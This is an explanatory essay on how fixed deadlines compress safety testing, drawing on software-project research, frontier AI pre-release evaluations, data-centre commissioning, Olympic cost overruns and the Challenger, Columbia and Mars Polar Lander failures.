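# How fixed deadlines affect safety testing in AI releases and AI infrastructure

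## Why late projects cut testing first

Safety testing checks, before people start to rely on a product, whether it can hurt them. Most of it happens near the end of a project, because testers need a finished or nearly finished product. Earlier work often runs late. If the deadline does not move, the team has less time than planned for the remaining work, most of which is testing. Project managers call this schedule compression. Engineers in spaceflight, construction and software have known about the problem for decades. It now also affects the companies that develop the most capable AI models and the builders of the data centres where those models run.

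### What a late project can give up

Managers usually picture the choice as a triangle whose sides are time, cost and scope, which means everything the finished product has to do. Microsoft's planning help page, *The project triangle*, gives the standard advice for finishing earlier, which is to spend more on resources or cut features. Microsoft treats quality as the outcome of the other three, while other versions of the triangle make it a corner of its own. *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?*, an analysis of the project-management literature, found that writers consistently include time and cost but disagree about quality, even though quality was more strongly linked to time and cost than scope was.

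When a late project cuts testing, quality can easily drop without anyone deciding to lower it. Overspending shows up in the accounts and customers notice missing features, but a skipped test has no visible effect until something fails.

Spending more money instead of cutting testing saves surprisingly little time late in a project. Frederick Brooks gave an example in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1970s book on managing software projects. Three people have four months for a job, or twelve person-months, and the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training the newcomers, so the three of them use up three person-months on work outside the plan. The team also has to divide the job again and allow more time for testing the parts together. At the end of the third month,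 the project is just as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a law he admitted was outrageously oversimplified.

The manager can then change only the date or the amount of work. Brooks thought a manager who would not move the date could either cut the work openly or watch it get "silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing".

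Brooks was writing from experience, and later research mostly supports him on quality. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The higher productivity is part of why managers like deadlines. The review also found effects of time pressure most often in quality assurance, the stage that includes testing, but this may be partly because quality assurance was one of the stages researchers had studied most.

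### What holds a deadline in place

None of this does much harm if the team can finish later. How easily a deadline can move varies a great deal, depending on what keeps it fixed.

| What holds the date | Example | What it costs to move |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A launch window to Mars | A wait of about 26 months for the next window |
| Law | A date in a statute or regulation | A change in the rules, a waiver or a breach |
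| Contract | Handover of a data centre to its customer | Damages for lateness and delayed income |
| Politics | An opening timed for a national anniversary | Embarrassment for whoever promised it |
| A company's own announcement | A product launch | Disappointed customers and investors, or a lead lost to a rival |

Only the first of these is outside human control. A deadline is immovable, in the sense that matters for testing, if the people doing the work cannot move it or consider the consequences of moving it unacceptable. Whether a deadline is immovable therefore depends partly on who faces it. A chief executive can postpone a product launch with one message, while an engineer three levels down may have to treat the same date as fixed.

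Deadlines that look firm can also turn out to be flexible. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. Workers drove the last spike in 1885, and the province stayed in Canada.

Contract deadlines tend to create more pressure because they put a price on each delay. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes data-centre developers demanding schedules with "little to no float", meaning almost no room for one task to slip without delaying the whole project. In its advice, the firm pairs these schedules with liquidated damages, sums that the parties fix in advance for late delivery. A contractor can then work out what another week of testing would cost, but it is much harder to estimate the cost of a fault that the extra week might have caught.

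The US Air Force has cut the planned test flights for a missile called HACM from seven to five. It is developing the missile, which is meant to fly at five times the speed of sound, under a fast-track procedure for prototypes. Such efforts are intended to last five years, according to *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The cut came after the design work ran late. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the programme had postponed its first design review to give engineers more time to finalise the hardware. Even with fewer flights planned, officials told the auditors that the schedule had "effectively zero margin left", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026), and one serious failure in flight would probably leave the programme unable to finish all five tests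 within the limit.

Both the deadline and the budget put pressure on the programme, and the public accounts don't show how much each contributed to the decision to cut two flights. When the cut was still a proposal, Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as a way to save money, because the contractor expected to go far over its budget. The five-year limit is also not very rigid, since the auditors found that fast-track programmes keep overrunning it.

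### Why the earlier work runs late

A fixed deadline reduces testing only when building runs late, which it usually does. One reason is optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost. In a particularly persistent form, which psychologists call the "planning fallacy", people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

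In the classic experiment, from Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. The interviewer asked when they would hand it in, when they would if everything went as well as possible, and when they would if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

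On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days but took 55.5, or 64% longer. Even their worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, about a week too short, though that difference was not statistically significant. Only 29.7% finished by their best-estimate date. The averages cover 33 students and exclude four who still had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true delay was worse than these figures suggest. Although the estimates were too short, students who predicted a later finish tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

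Because a thesis is an unusual task, the researchers ran a second study on everyday work, which is more relevant to deadlines. Sixty-two of its students had a school project with a due date set by someone else. On average, they had 12.9 days until the deadline, planned to finish in 5.9, and reported finishing in 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. If they had set aside the planned week of slack for testing, only about two days of it would have been left. The students' projects had no test phase, and the completion times were self-reported, so the study illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it in industry.

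In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and 7% were about how similar work had gone before. When the researchers told another group to connect past experience to the current task, the bias disappeared. Reference class forecasting applies the same remedy to large projects by estimating their time or cost from the results of similar finished projects.

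Some low estimates, however, are deliberate. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Flyvbjerg, a scholar of very large projects, separates optimism bias, which is not deliberate, from what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate cost or time to get a project approved. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), prepared for a public inquiry into a troubled tram line, describes both as deception, with optimism bias as self-deception. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who had asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

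It is hard to say how common deliberate underestimation is. Flyvbjerg debated the question in 2003 with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky in 1979. Flyvbjerg's side argued that if experts were merely too hopeful, decades of overruns should have taught them better. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that people often fail to learn from their own or other people's mistakes. The two sides later agreed that honest optimism explains more when stakes and pressure are low, as with a student's thesis, and that deliberate understatement explains more when billions of dollars or a minister's favourite project depend on the estimate. That seems sensible, but the overruns can't confirm it, because both explanations predict estimates that are always too low. The case for deceit therefore has to rest on testimony like the engineer's and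 on who stood to gain.

Better data will help a planner who is sincerely too optimistic about testing time, but it will do little for one who already has the data and has promised a test period that nobody expects the project to keep.

### The squeeze in figures

Suppose a team has 16 weeks, 12 for building and 4 for testing, and building runs 20% over, or 2.4 weeks. If the launch date stays fixed and the delay comes out of testing time, 1.6 weeks of testing remain. A delay equal to 15% of the whole schedule has then cut testing by 60%.

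The general rule is simple:

share of testing lost = overrun rate × (building time ÷ testing time)

In the example, the ratio of building time to testing time is 3, so each 1% overrun in building removes 3% of the testing time, and an overrun of one third removes all of it. The ratio matters as much as the delay, as three ways of dividing the same 16 weeks show.

| Weeks of building and testing | Ratio | Testing lost at 10% overrun | Testing lost at 20% overrun |
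|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 12 and 4 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 15 and 1 | 15 | All of it | All of it |

Brooks recommended a schedule close to the first row. His rule of thumb gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the complete system. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. Even this schedule, which is generous to testing, puts three times as much work before the final system test as it leaves for the test itself, the same ratio as in the 12-and-4 plan.

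The rule assumes that testing can't start until building ends, so it overstates the loss where testers can begin on finished parts. In another respect it understates the loss, because it treats the amount of testing needed as fixed. Brooks pointed out that testing time depends on the number and subtlety of errors. If time pressure lowers quality, as most of the studies in the review by Kuutila and colleagues suggest, a team that hurried to finish building will hand over more errors and so need more testing in less time.

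Schedule problems also appear late. Many of the projects Brooks studied were on schedule until system testing began. By then the full staff is on the payroll and others have planned around the delivery date, so a delay costs more than at any earlier point.

### From training to launch

Each release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable at the time, follows roughly the same order. First, the developer trains the model. Its staff then test what the model can do, especially abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Outside organisations run further tests. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. It writes a system card, a public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Finally, its leaders decide whether to launch.

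In practice the steps overlap. Developers test early versions during training, and after a worrying result they can go back to work on the safeguards and then test again.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which risks they test for and what they must do before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine defined levels of capability that would call for stronger protection, and nine included conditions under which the company would halt a launch. Such a condition is a release gate, which the developer must meet before launch, whatever the planned date. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a hurried test misses that capability, the developer can release the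 model without those safeguards.

The main external evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, are METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. METR is a research non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and it introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive or scheme against the people using them. All three evaluators depend on the developer for access to a model before the launch decision, and for how long they have to test it, known as the testing window.

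Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators who get one to three weeks with a model can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have reason to hesitate over giving evaluators that long. It could delay the launch, and the model may change a good deal in those weeks, so evaluators may test something different from what the public gets. Waiting for the final version solves that second problem but pushes the outside tests closer to the launch date. The paper's argument draws on published evaluations and expert discussion, because nobody seems to have run the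 same evaluation over a short and a long period and compared the results.

### From factory to full-system test

Data centres have their own test sequence, which engineers call commissioning. *Commissioning & Performance Validation*, guidance from the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE, divides it into five levels. In the first four, engineers test equipment at the factory, check its delivery and installation, confirm each component is ready to run, and test each system separately. At level 5, they run everything together for the first time and deliberately cause failures to see how the whole facility copes. Mission Critical Magazine's version adds a design review at the start and ends with the same integrated test.

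The final test, level 5, can't be moved earlier because a backup generator and a cooling system can each pass alone and still fail together when the power cuts out. ASHRAE describes builders handing over equipment in smaller blocks so that engineers can start much of the other testing sooner, which lowers the ratio of building time to testing time for everything except level 5. AI data centres need the earlier start because construction often begins before the designs are complete, and the resulting delays put pressure on engineers to finish commissioning by the contract date. Operators normally train near the end of level 5, but on hurried projects they often can't, so the written procedures for running the building may go untried until customers are already using it.

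## The Olympic Games: when the date holds, the cost rises

Few construction projects have a firmer deadline than the Olympic Games. A city usually wins the right to host about seven years ahead, with the opening date already set. Researchers also have decades of figures on the Games' planned and actual costs, so they can examine what organizers give up to meet a fixed date.

The best-known figures on Olympic cost overruns come from a University of Oxford study, *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020), which compares each host's estimate at the time of its bid with the final cost. A city that estimated $8 billion and spent $12 billion would have an overrun of 50%. The figures exclude inflation and cover the cost of staging the event and building the venues, athletes' village and media centres. They leave out roads, railways, airports and hotels, which often cost more than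 the Games themselves.

Reliable figures existed for only 19 of the 30 Games held between 1960 and 2016. All 19 went over budget. The average overrun was 172%, meaning a final cost of 2.7 times the estimate. Overruns ranged from 2% for Beijing in 2008 to 720% for Montreal in 1976. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) extended the sample to 23 Games, including Paris 2024, and found an average overrun of 159%. The Paris figure relies on a late estimate.

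The median overrun, 118% in both papers, is probably safer to use than the average, because a single Games can change the average a lot. Without Montreal, the 2020 average falls from 172% to about 142%. An earlier version, *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016), gave an average of 156% for the same 19 Games. It went to press before the Rio Games and used a forecast overrun of 51% for them. The later figure for Rio was 352%, and that revision accounts for the whole rise in the average from 156% to 172%.

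### On time and over budget

The Oxford researchers also compared the Games with other large projects. This table shows delays from the 2020 paper as a share of the planned schedule. The 2024 update used a larger database and found smaller cost overruns for several project types.

| Project type | Average delay | Average cost overrun (2020 paper) | Average cost overrun (2024 update) |
|---|---|---|---|
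| Roads | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 34% | Not listed |
| Energy | 38% | 36% | No single figure |
| Rail | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Dams | 44% | 90% | 71% |
| IT | 37% | 107% | 73% |
| Olympic Games | 0% | 172% | 159% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the bottom row as follows. When the price of steel jumps or a design turns out to be wrong, the managers of a railway project can finish later or build less. An Olympic host can't open the Games late, and it can't cut much because the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and the sports federations set the events and the technical standards. The host must pay the extra cost because it has guaranteed to cover any overrun.

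Olympic budgets include a reserve for surprises, but it is usually tiny. London's bid for the 2012 Games set aside 4.3%, and the cost ran 76% over budget. Once the reserve is gone, senior managers have to spend their time finding money and dealing with bad press. This leaves them less time for the building work, which can lead to more problems and higher costs.

The fixed date is one of six causes of cost overruns in the 2020 paper. Another is that hosts can hardly ever pull out. Denver, which gave up the 1976 Winter Games after a referendum, is the only city that has done so. A third is the guarantee to cover overruns, which the paper calls "Blank Check Syndrome". A fourth is "tight coupling", which means that the requirements leave so little margin that a small problem in one place can cause others elsewhere. A fifth is "Eternal Beginner Syndrome", which means that most hosts have never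 run the Games before, or not for decades.

The last cause is the long planning period. Planning takes seven to eleven years, long enough for a recession, a rise in construction prices or a terrorist attack that pushes up the cost of security. According to the paper, at many Games little happens in the first two or three years after the city wins the bid. Some of the rush at the end therefore comes from a slow start, and with a later opening date, cities might simply have started more slowly.

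### How much the deadline explains

The table does not prove that holding a fixed date raises costs, and the Oxford researchers' own claims about the link vary in strength. In all three versions of their study, they say that the high overruns "may be related" to the deadline. The abstract of the 2020 paper makes a stronger claim, listing fixed deadlines among the causes identified. In an endnote, however, the researchers concede that attempts to find the mechanism behind cost patterns like these probably involve some "arbitrariness and speculation".

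Every Games in the original sample had a fixed date, so there are no Games without one for comparison. The shared deadline can't explain why Beijing went 2% over budget and Montreal 720%. Comparing the Games with railways or dams doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline either, because those projects also differ from the Games in the other five respects.

The other rows of the table also don't appear to show projects trading time for money. IT projects and roads have almost the same average delay, but their cost overruns in the 2020 paper are 107% and 20%. The 2024 update also found one type of project with a higher average overrun than the Olympics. Nuclear waste storage averaged 238%, although it has no event date to meet.

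Low bids are another possible explanation for the overruns. Cities had to compete for the Games, which gave them a reason to bid low. The studies measure overruns from the bid, so any cost a bid leaves out later counts as an overrun, whatever happens to the schedule. Weitzmann and Preuss (2025), in *The causes of Olympic stadium cost overruns from 2000 to 2020*, found that the bids for Athens, Turin, Vancouver and PyeongChang included no cost for building or renovating the Olympic stadium. Budzier and Flyvbjerg themselves cite research showing that the IOC pressed Tokyo's organisers to publish budgets below experts' forecasts.

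The stadium study, however, has more direct evidence about deadlines than the Oxford comparison. Weitzmann and Preuss searched bid documents, official reports, academic articles and news coverage to find out why costs rose at eleven Olympic stadiums. At five of them (Sydney, Athens, Beijing, London and Tokyo), they found that construction was delayed or had too little time, and that extra money was spent to finish before the Games. In Athens, the organisers added a roof at short notice and its cost rose sharply. In London, long spells of rain stopped work.

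Time was far from the only reason costs rose. They also rose at seven stadiums because hosts used the project to develop the city or region, and at five because of a lack of experience. The study counts how many stadiums each cause affected but not how much money it added, and its most common source was newspaper articles. It is decent evidence that the fixed date made some stadiums more expensive, but nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

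### The dispute over the numbers

The most detailed criticism of the Oxford figures comes from Preuss (2022), in *Re-analysis, measurement and misperceptions of cost overruns at Olympic Games*. He could not reproduce the results for the Games since 2000. In his view, some of the Oxford data include general infrastructure that the study meant to exclude. He also objects that bids and final reports often cover different lists of venues, so comparing them produces extreme overruns that never happened.

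Some of this is persuasive. For Turin, he traces the Oxford cost figure to a source that included wider infrastructure, while the overrun seems to come from a different one. His argument about London is wrong. He says the city can't have spent $15 billion on venues, since that would buy about eleven new stadiums at the price of Wembley, but the Oxford figure also includes the cost of running the event.

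Preuss estimates that venue costs overran by between 13% and 178%, or by at most 56% if Sochi is excluded. His sample also has gaps. It covers only the largest types of venue, and it leaves out Rio because the organisers had not published final accounts.

The two sides have also questioned each other's independence and openness. When the IOC attacked the 2020 paper, it cited an earlier study by Preuss and two colleagues. Flyvbjerg then asked the IOC's president in an open letter whether the IOC had paid for that study. Preuss told Play the Game that the IOC's research centre had supported it with €30,000 (*The unpredictable financial costs of hosting the Olympic Games*, 2021). His 2022 paper declares no IOC funding, though some of its data came from a consultancy that works for the IOC.

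Flyvbjerg insisted in his letter that the Oxford numbers don't include any wider infrastructure. But when Play the Game asked which budget items he had counted as running costs and which as venues, he said he and his co-authors did not have time to find the material. That is a weak answer, because the main complaint is about what went into the totals. The 2024 update reports that Preuss now accepts that every Games runs over budget, but that the size and causes of the overruns are still in dispute. It doesn't answer his criticisms point by point.

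If Preuss is right, most recent Games went over budget by about as much as an ordinary road, bridge or railway, so there would be no exceptional overrun to attribute to the fixed date. Yet he agrees with the Oxford researchers that fixed deadlines push costs up, because finishing in a rush "is always more expensive than adhering to the schedule". It remains unclear whether the Games do much worse than other projects and, if they do, whether the deadline is the reason.

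### When the date did move

The Covid-19 pandemic delayed the 2020 Tokyo Games to 2021. According to Play the Game, the organisers put the cost of the extra year at $2.8 billion, two thirds of it public money. Budzier and Flyvbjerg now give the average Olympic delay as 0.34%, up from zero before the postponement.

Preuss takes Tokyo as a sign that moving the date costs more than rushing to meet it. It isn't a very good test. The organisers had to keep an almost finished event on hold for a year during a pandemic, which is quite different from giving builders a few more months when they first fall behind. Most of the increase in Tokyo's costs also came before the postponement. The bid had projected $7.3 billion, and by December 2019 Japan's auditors expected the total to exceed $22 billion. (These totals are broader than the Oxford ones.)

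The opening date of the Tokyo Olympics was moved, but only because of a pandemic. A contractor running late on a stadium could not have expected a postponement.

### Whether safety gave way too

Hosts also cut back their plans, and they have more room to do so than the Oxford explanation suggests. Preuss shows how flexible the requirements have become with the examples of Athens, which left its swimming pool without a roof, and PyeongChang, which reduced the capacity of its venues. In 2015, Tokyo replaced its first stadium plan with a cheaper one. These changes may have made spectators less comfortable, but none of them shows that anyone accepted a less safe building.

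The cost studies can't show whether safety suffered. A venue that skipped half its planned inspections would still count as on time if it opened by the deadline, and it might even cost less than one that completed them all.

The stadium study does show hosts paying to fix known problems. Weitzmann and Preuss write that before the Games, Rio had to repair structural weaknesses in the roof of a stadium that was only about ten years old. In Vancouver, a storm and heavy snow damaged the stadium roof, which then needed extensive repairs. Turin's stadium did not meet the standard security requirements, and upgrading it added to the cost.

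These cases are mildly reassuring, but they come from a search for reasons why costs rose. Such a search will miss a fault that nobody noticed because an inspection was too short, since nobody paid to repair it. This is the kind of failure that a tight schedule is most likely to cause.

Before the Games, organisers hold test events, which are trial competitions in the new venues. Preuss estimates that venues need about five years from the start of procurement to the Games, a period meant to allow for both delays and test events. Late construction can leave less time for these trials, as it can for any testing at the end of a project.

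To show that a fixed opening date made a venue dangerous, investigators would need to compare the testing the organisers planned with the testing they did, and trace a failure to a check the organisers shortened or skipped. A collapse shortly before an opening ceremony would not be enough by itself, because a bad design can also fail on a relaxed schedule.

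## Space launches: Challenger, Columbia and the Mars launch windows

Spaceflight inquiries come closer to this kind of proof than the Olympic studies do. Investigators could question managers under oath and read their schedules, and in one case they identified a test that engineers should have repeated. NASA has also both met and skipped launch windows to Mars, so its missions allow a rough comparison between launching on schedule and waiting.

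### Challenger and the flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The schedule pressure behind that launch came from a promised number of flights rather than one fixed date. NASA had promoted the shuttle as routine and economical, which required frequent flights. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986.

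By then NASA had only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, and technicians took 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles. Crew training suffered most from delays because it came last in the preparations, as testing does in other projects. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Rogers Commission that someone would soon have had to demand a postponement because a crew would not be ready.

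Frequent flights also left less time to learn from each one. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, too late for the formal review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and reported that hot gas had eroded a seal. The findings probably wouldn't have stopped the launch, since managers had accepted similar damage before, but the flight rate had weakened a safety check.

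### The night before the launch

The eroded seal was an O-ring, a rubber ring that stopped hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and that flight also had the worst leak past a seal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

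That evening, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Witnesses recalled him asking whether the company expected NASA to wait until April. Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but only to point out how a 53°F limit could affect the schedule.

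Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers made the final decision without the engineers, and at about 11 pm the company recommended launching.

Normally a contractor had to show that a flight was safe. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not realise until days later that the roles had switched. The engineers could not prove it. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved, but he had no figures for the danger, and someone pointed out that a seal had also leaked on a 75°F launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, observed that the engineers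 could never have proved that the joints would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

Once the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, the missing data counted in favour of launching, when it should have counted against it. This could happen with any shortened test programme, because the less testing a team has done, the less evidence its critics have.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It found no pressure from outside NASA on the launch decision, despite rumours that officials wanted the shuttle in orbit for the State of the Union address. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections.

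NASA could have waited for warmer weather to launch Challenger. It had already called off an attempt on the 27th because of crosswinds. There is fairly strong evidence of pressure to launch, but it points to the flight rate and an important customer rather than a fixed deadline.

### Columbia and 19 February 2004

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The inquiry looked into schedule pressure after several NASA employees, unprompted, brought up a launch planned for more than a year after the accident.

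A shuttle was due to carry a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, completing the station's American core. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date resulted from a cost-cutting exercise. A task force had recommended at most four shuttle flights to the station a year, and when planners rearranged the missions, Node 2 fell on that day. Managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could move it if necessary.

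The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. Meeting the date became the test of whether it could. By late summer 2002, after several delays, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet the date.

Managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and more than half of their slides typically covered the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to the launch date. To regain time, staff reduced some tests, did more tasks in parallel and planned to work through holidays. They also skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements.

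On a December 2002 slide, managers estimated that the launch would most likely fall between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but they kept 19 February as the target. They were therefore taking extra risks for a date they did not expect to meet.

The damage to Columbia's wing is more closely linked to a postponed investigation than to the reduced tests, to which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not trace it. In October 2002, another shuttle lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank. Specialists recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required engineers to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers refused, which they had never done for a known foam loss from that spot. They instead gave engineers until after the next flight to investigate, and later extended the deadline until after Columbia's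 flight.

If the next flight had slipped past early December, NASA would have missed the Node 2 date and left the station's crew in orbit beyond the agreed limit of 180 days, so managers had two reasons to keep flying. During Columbia's mission, Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, asked about the foam strike mostly because it might affect the next launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's commitment to the date influenced many decisions before the flight. On the foam, it wrote only that the commitment "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both strikes. It did not conclude that the date caused the accident. It recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks that any extra risk taken to meet a deadline was acceptable, but it did not call for NASA to give up deadlines.

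Much of the evidence about pressure comes from interviews after the accident, when people may have given the date more importance than it had at the time. Harold Gehman, who chaired the inquiry, said every manager had denied that there was schedule pressure, while every worker had reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The investigators sided with the workers, and the slides and the screensaver are good evidence for that view because they date from before the accident.

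### Deadline pressure or accepted damage?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the first accident differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years, NASA's managers and engineers had examined each case of O-ring damage, found reasons to consider the risk acceptable and flown again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal seem more normal, a process she called the "normalisation of deviance". In her view, the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to save time, and those who demanded figures from Boisjoly were applying NASA's usual standards of evidence.

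Several facts support her. The Rogers Commission found that Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of the O-ring problem and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. On 9 January, long before anyone forecast the cold, Thiokol certified Challenger's boosters without mentioning the O-rings. The crosswind delay shows that managers would postpone a launch for a danger they recognised.

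Foam loss was also a long-standing problem. Shuttle design rules prohibited dangerous debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Debris damaged more than 300 tiles on the first flight in 1981, two decades before NASA set the Node 2 launch date.

But the two explanations overlap. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) lists "production pressures" among the features of NASA's culture that, in Vaughan's view, led people to accept the damage. Feynman described one way this could happen. When engineers can't work fast enough to meet strict safety criteria on schedule, he wrote, people gradually alter the criteria so they can still certify flights in time.

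Vaughan's account better explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, but it explains less well why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation within half an hour of hearing their customer's objections. The difference matters for prevention because extra time helps little if the people who have it no longer see a problem to investigate.

The Columbia inquiry also used the idea of normalised deviance and drew close parallels between the two accidents. According to NASA's history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that made the comparison, so it isn't independent support for her view.

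### An independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving some safety decisions from the people responsible for the schedule to a new technical authority. The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could waive a technical standard. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own restriction, and shuttle managers could not have decided for themselves that the October foam loss was not an anomaly.

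NASA gave this role to its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior engineers outside the shuttle programme's management. Before shuttle flights resumed in 2005, some outside reviewers wrote in observations published by SpaceRef that NASA had concentrated on the 15 changes required before the next launch and missed chances to address deeper organisational problems. NASA later replaced the arrangement with a broader system of engineering, safety and medical authorities, who could take disagreements to the head of the agency.

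In 2006, three months before a planned shuttle launch, NASA had again delivered a redesigned fuel tank before completing the tests of whether it was safe, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. At the readiness review in June, the chief engineer and the head of safety voted against launching because of the remaining foam risk. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

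The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, because a risky flight will usually succeed. The process had improved since 1986 in that the objections reached the person making the decision. But that person was also responsible for the schedule, as the chief executive of an AI company usually is when safety staff object to a release.

### Launching to Mars on time

Launch dates for missions to other planets are much firmer than ordinary shuttle dates, and one had affected safety work even before Challenger was lost. In May 1986, two shuttles were each due to carry a Jupiter-bound spacecraft attached to a Centaur booster full of volatile propellant. Missing the window meant waiting a year. The Rogers Commission found that, because of the rush, NASA had not approved safety improvements for these two boosters, though it planned to make them on a later military version. After the accident,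 NASA allotted more than $75 million to add them. The accident had made everyone more cautious, but the improvements were clearly possible once there was time. NASA cancelled the shuttle version of Centaur before it flew.

Mars Polar Lander met its launch window in January 1999 and reached the planet on 3 December, but NASA never heard from it after it entered the atmosphere.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor meant to detect the ground and trigger engine shutdown. The legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor send a brief false signal. The software should have ignored this signal but stored it as a landing. When the software began checking for touchdown, about 130 feet (40 metres) up, it would have found the stored signal and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel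 Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

Engineers had tested the unfolding legs before launch, but a design mistake had left the sensors wired incorrectly, so they sent no signals during the test, according to Tom Young, who led the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In January 2000, the sensors on a similar lander tripped in four out of five tests, Spaceflight Now reported. Repeating the original test once would therefore have had a good chance of revealing the false signal.

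The incomplete test also misled people who later checked the design. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft to a navigation error in September 1999, more than 50 specialists looked for ways Polar Lander could fail and listed a false touchdown signal among them. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) says that the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the specialists with no concerns.

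The lander sent no data during its descent, so the explanation remains unconfirmed, although the JPL Special Review Board had "little doubt" about it. It is less clear that the launch window was why nobody repeated the test, because the project was short of money as well as time. NASA had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier low-cost mission, and Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, wrote that the two 1998 Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.

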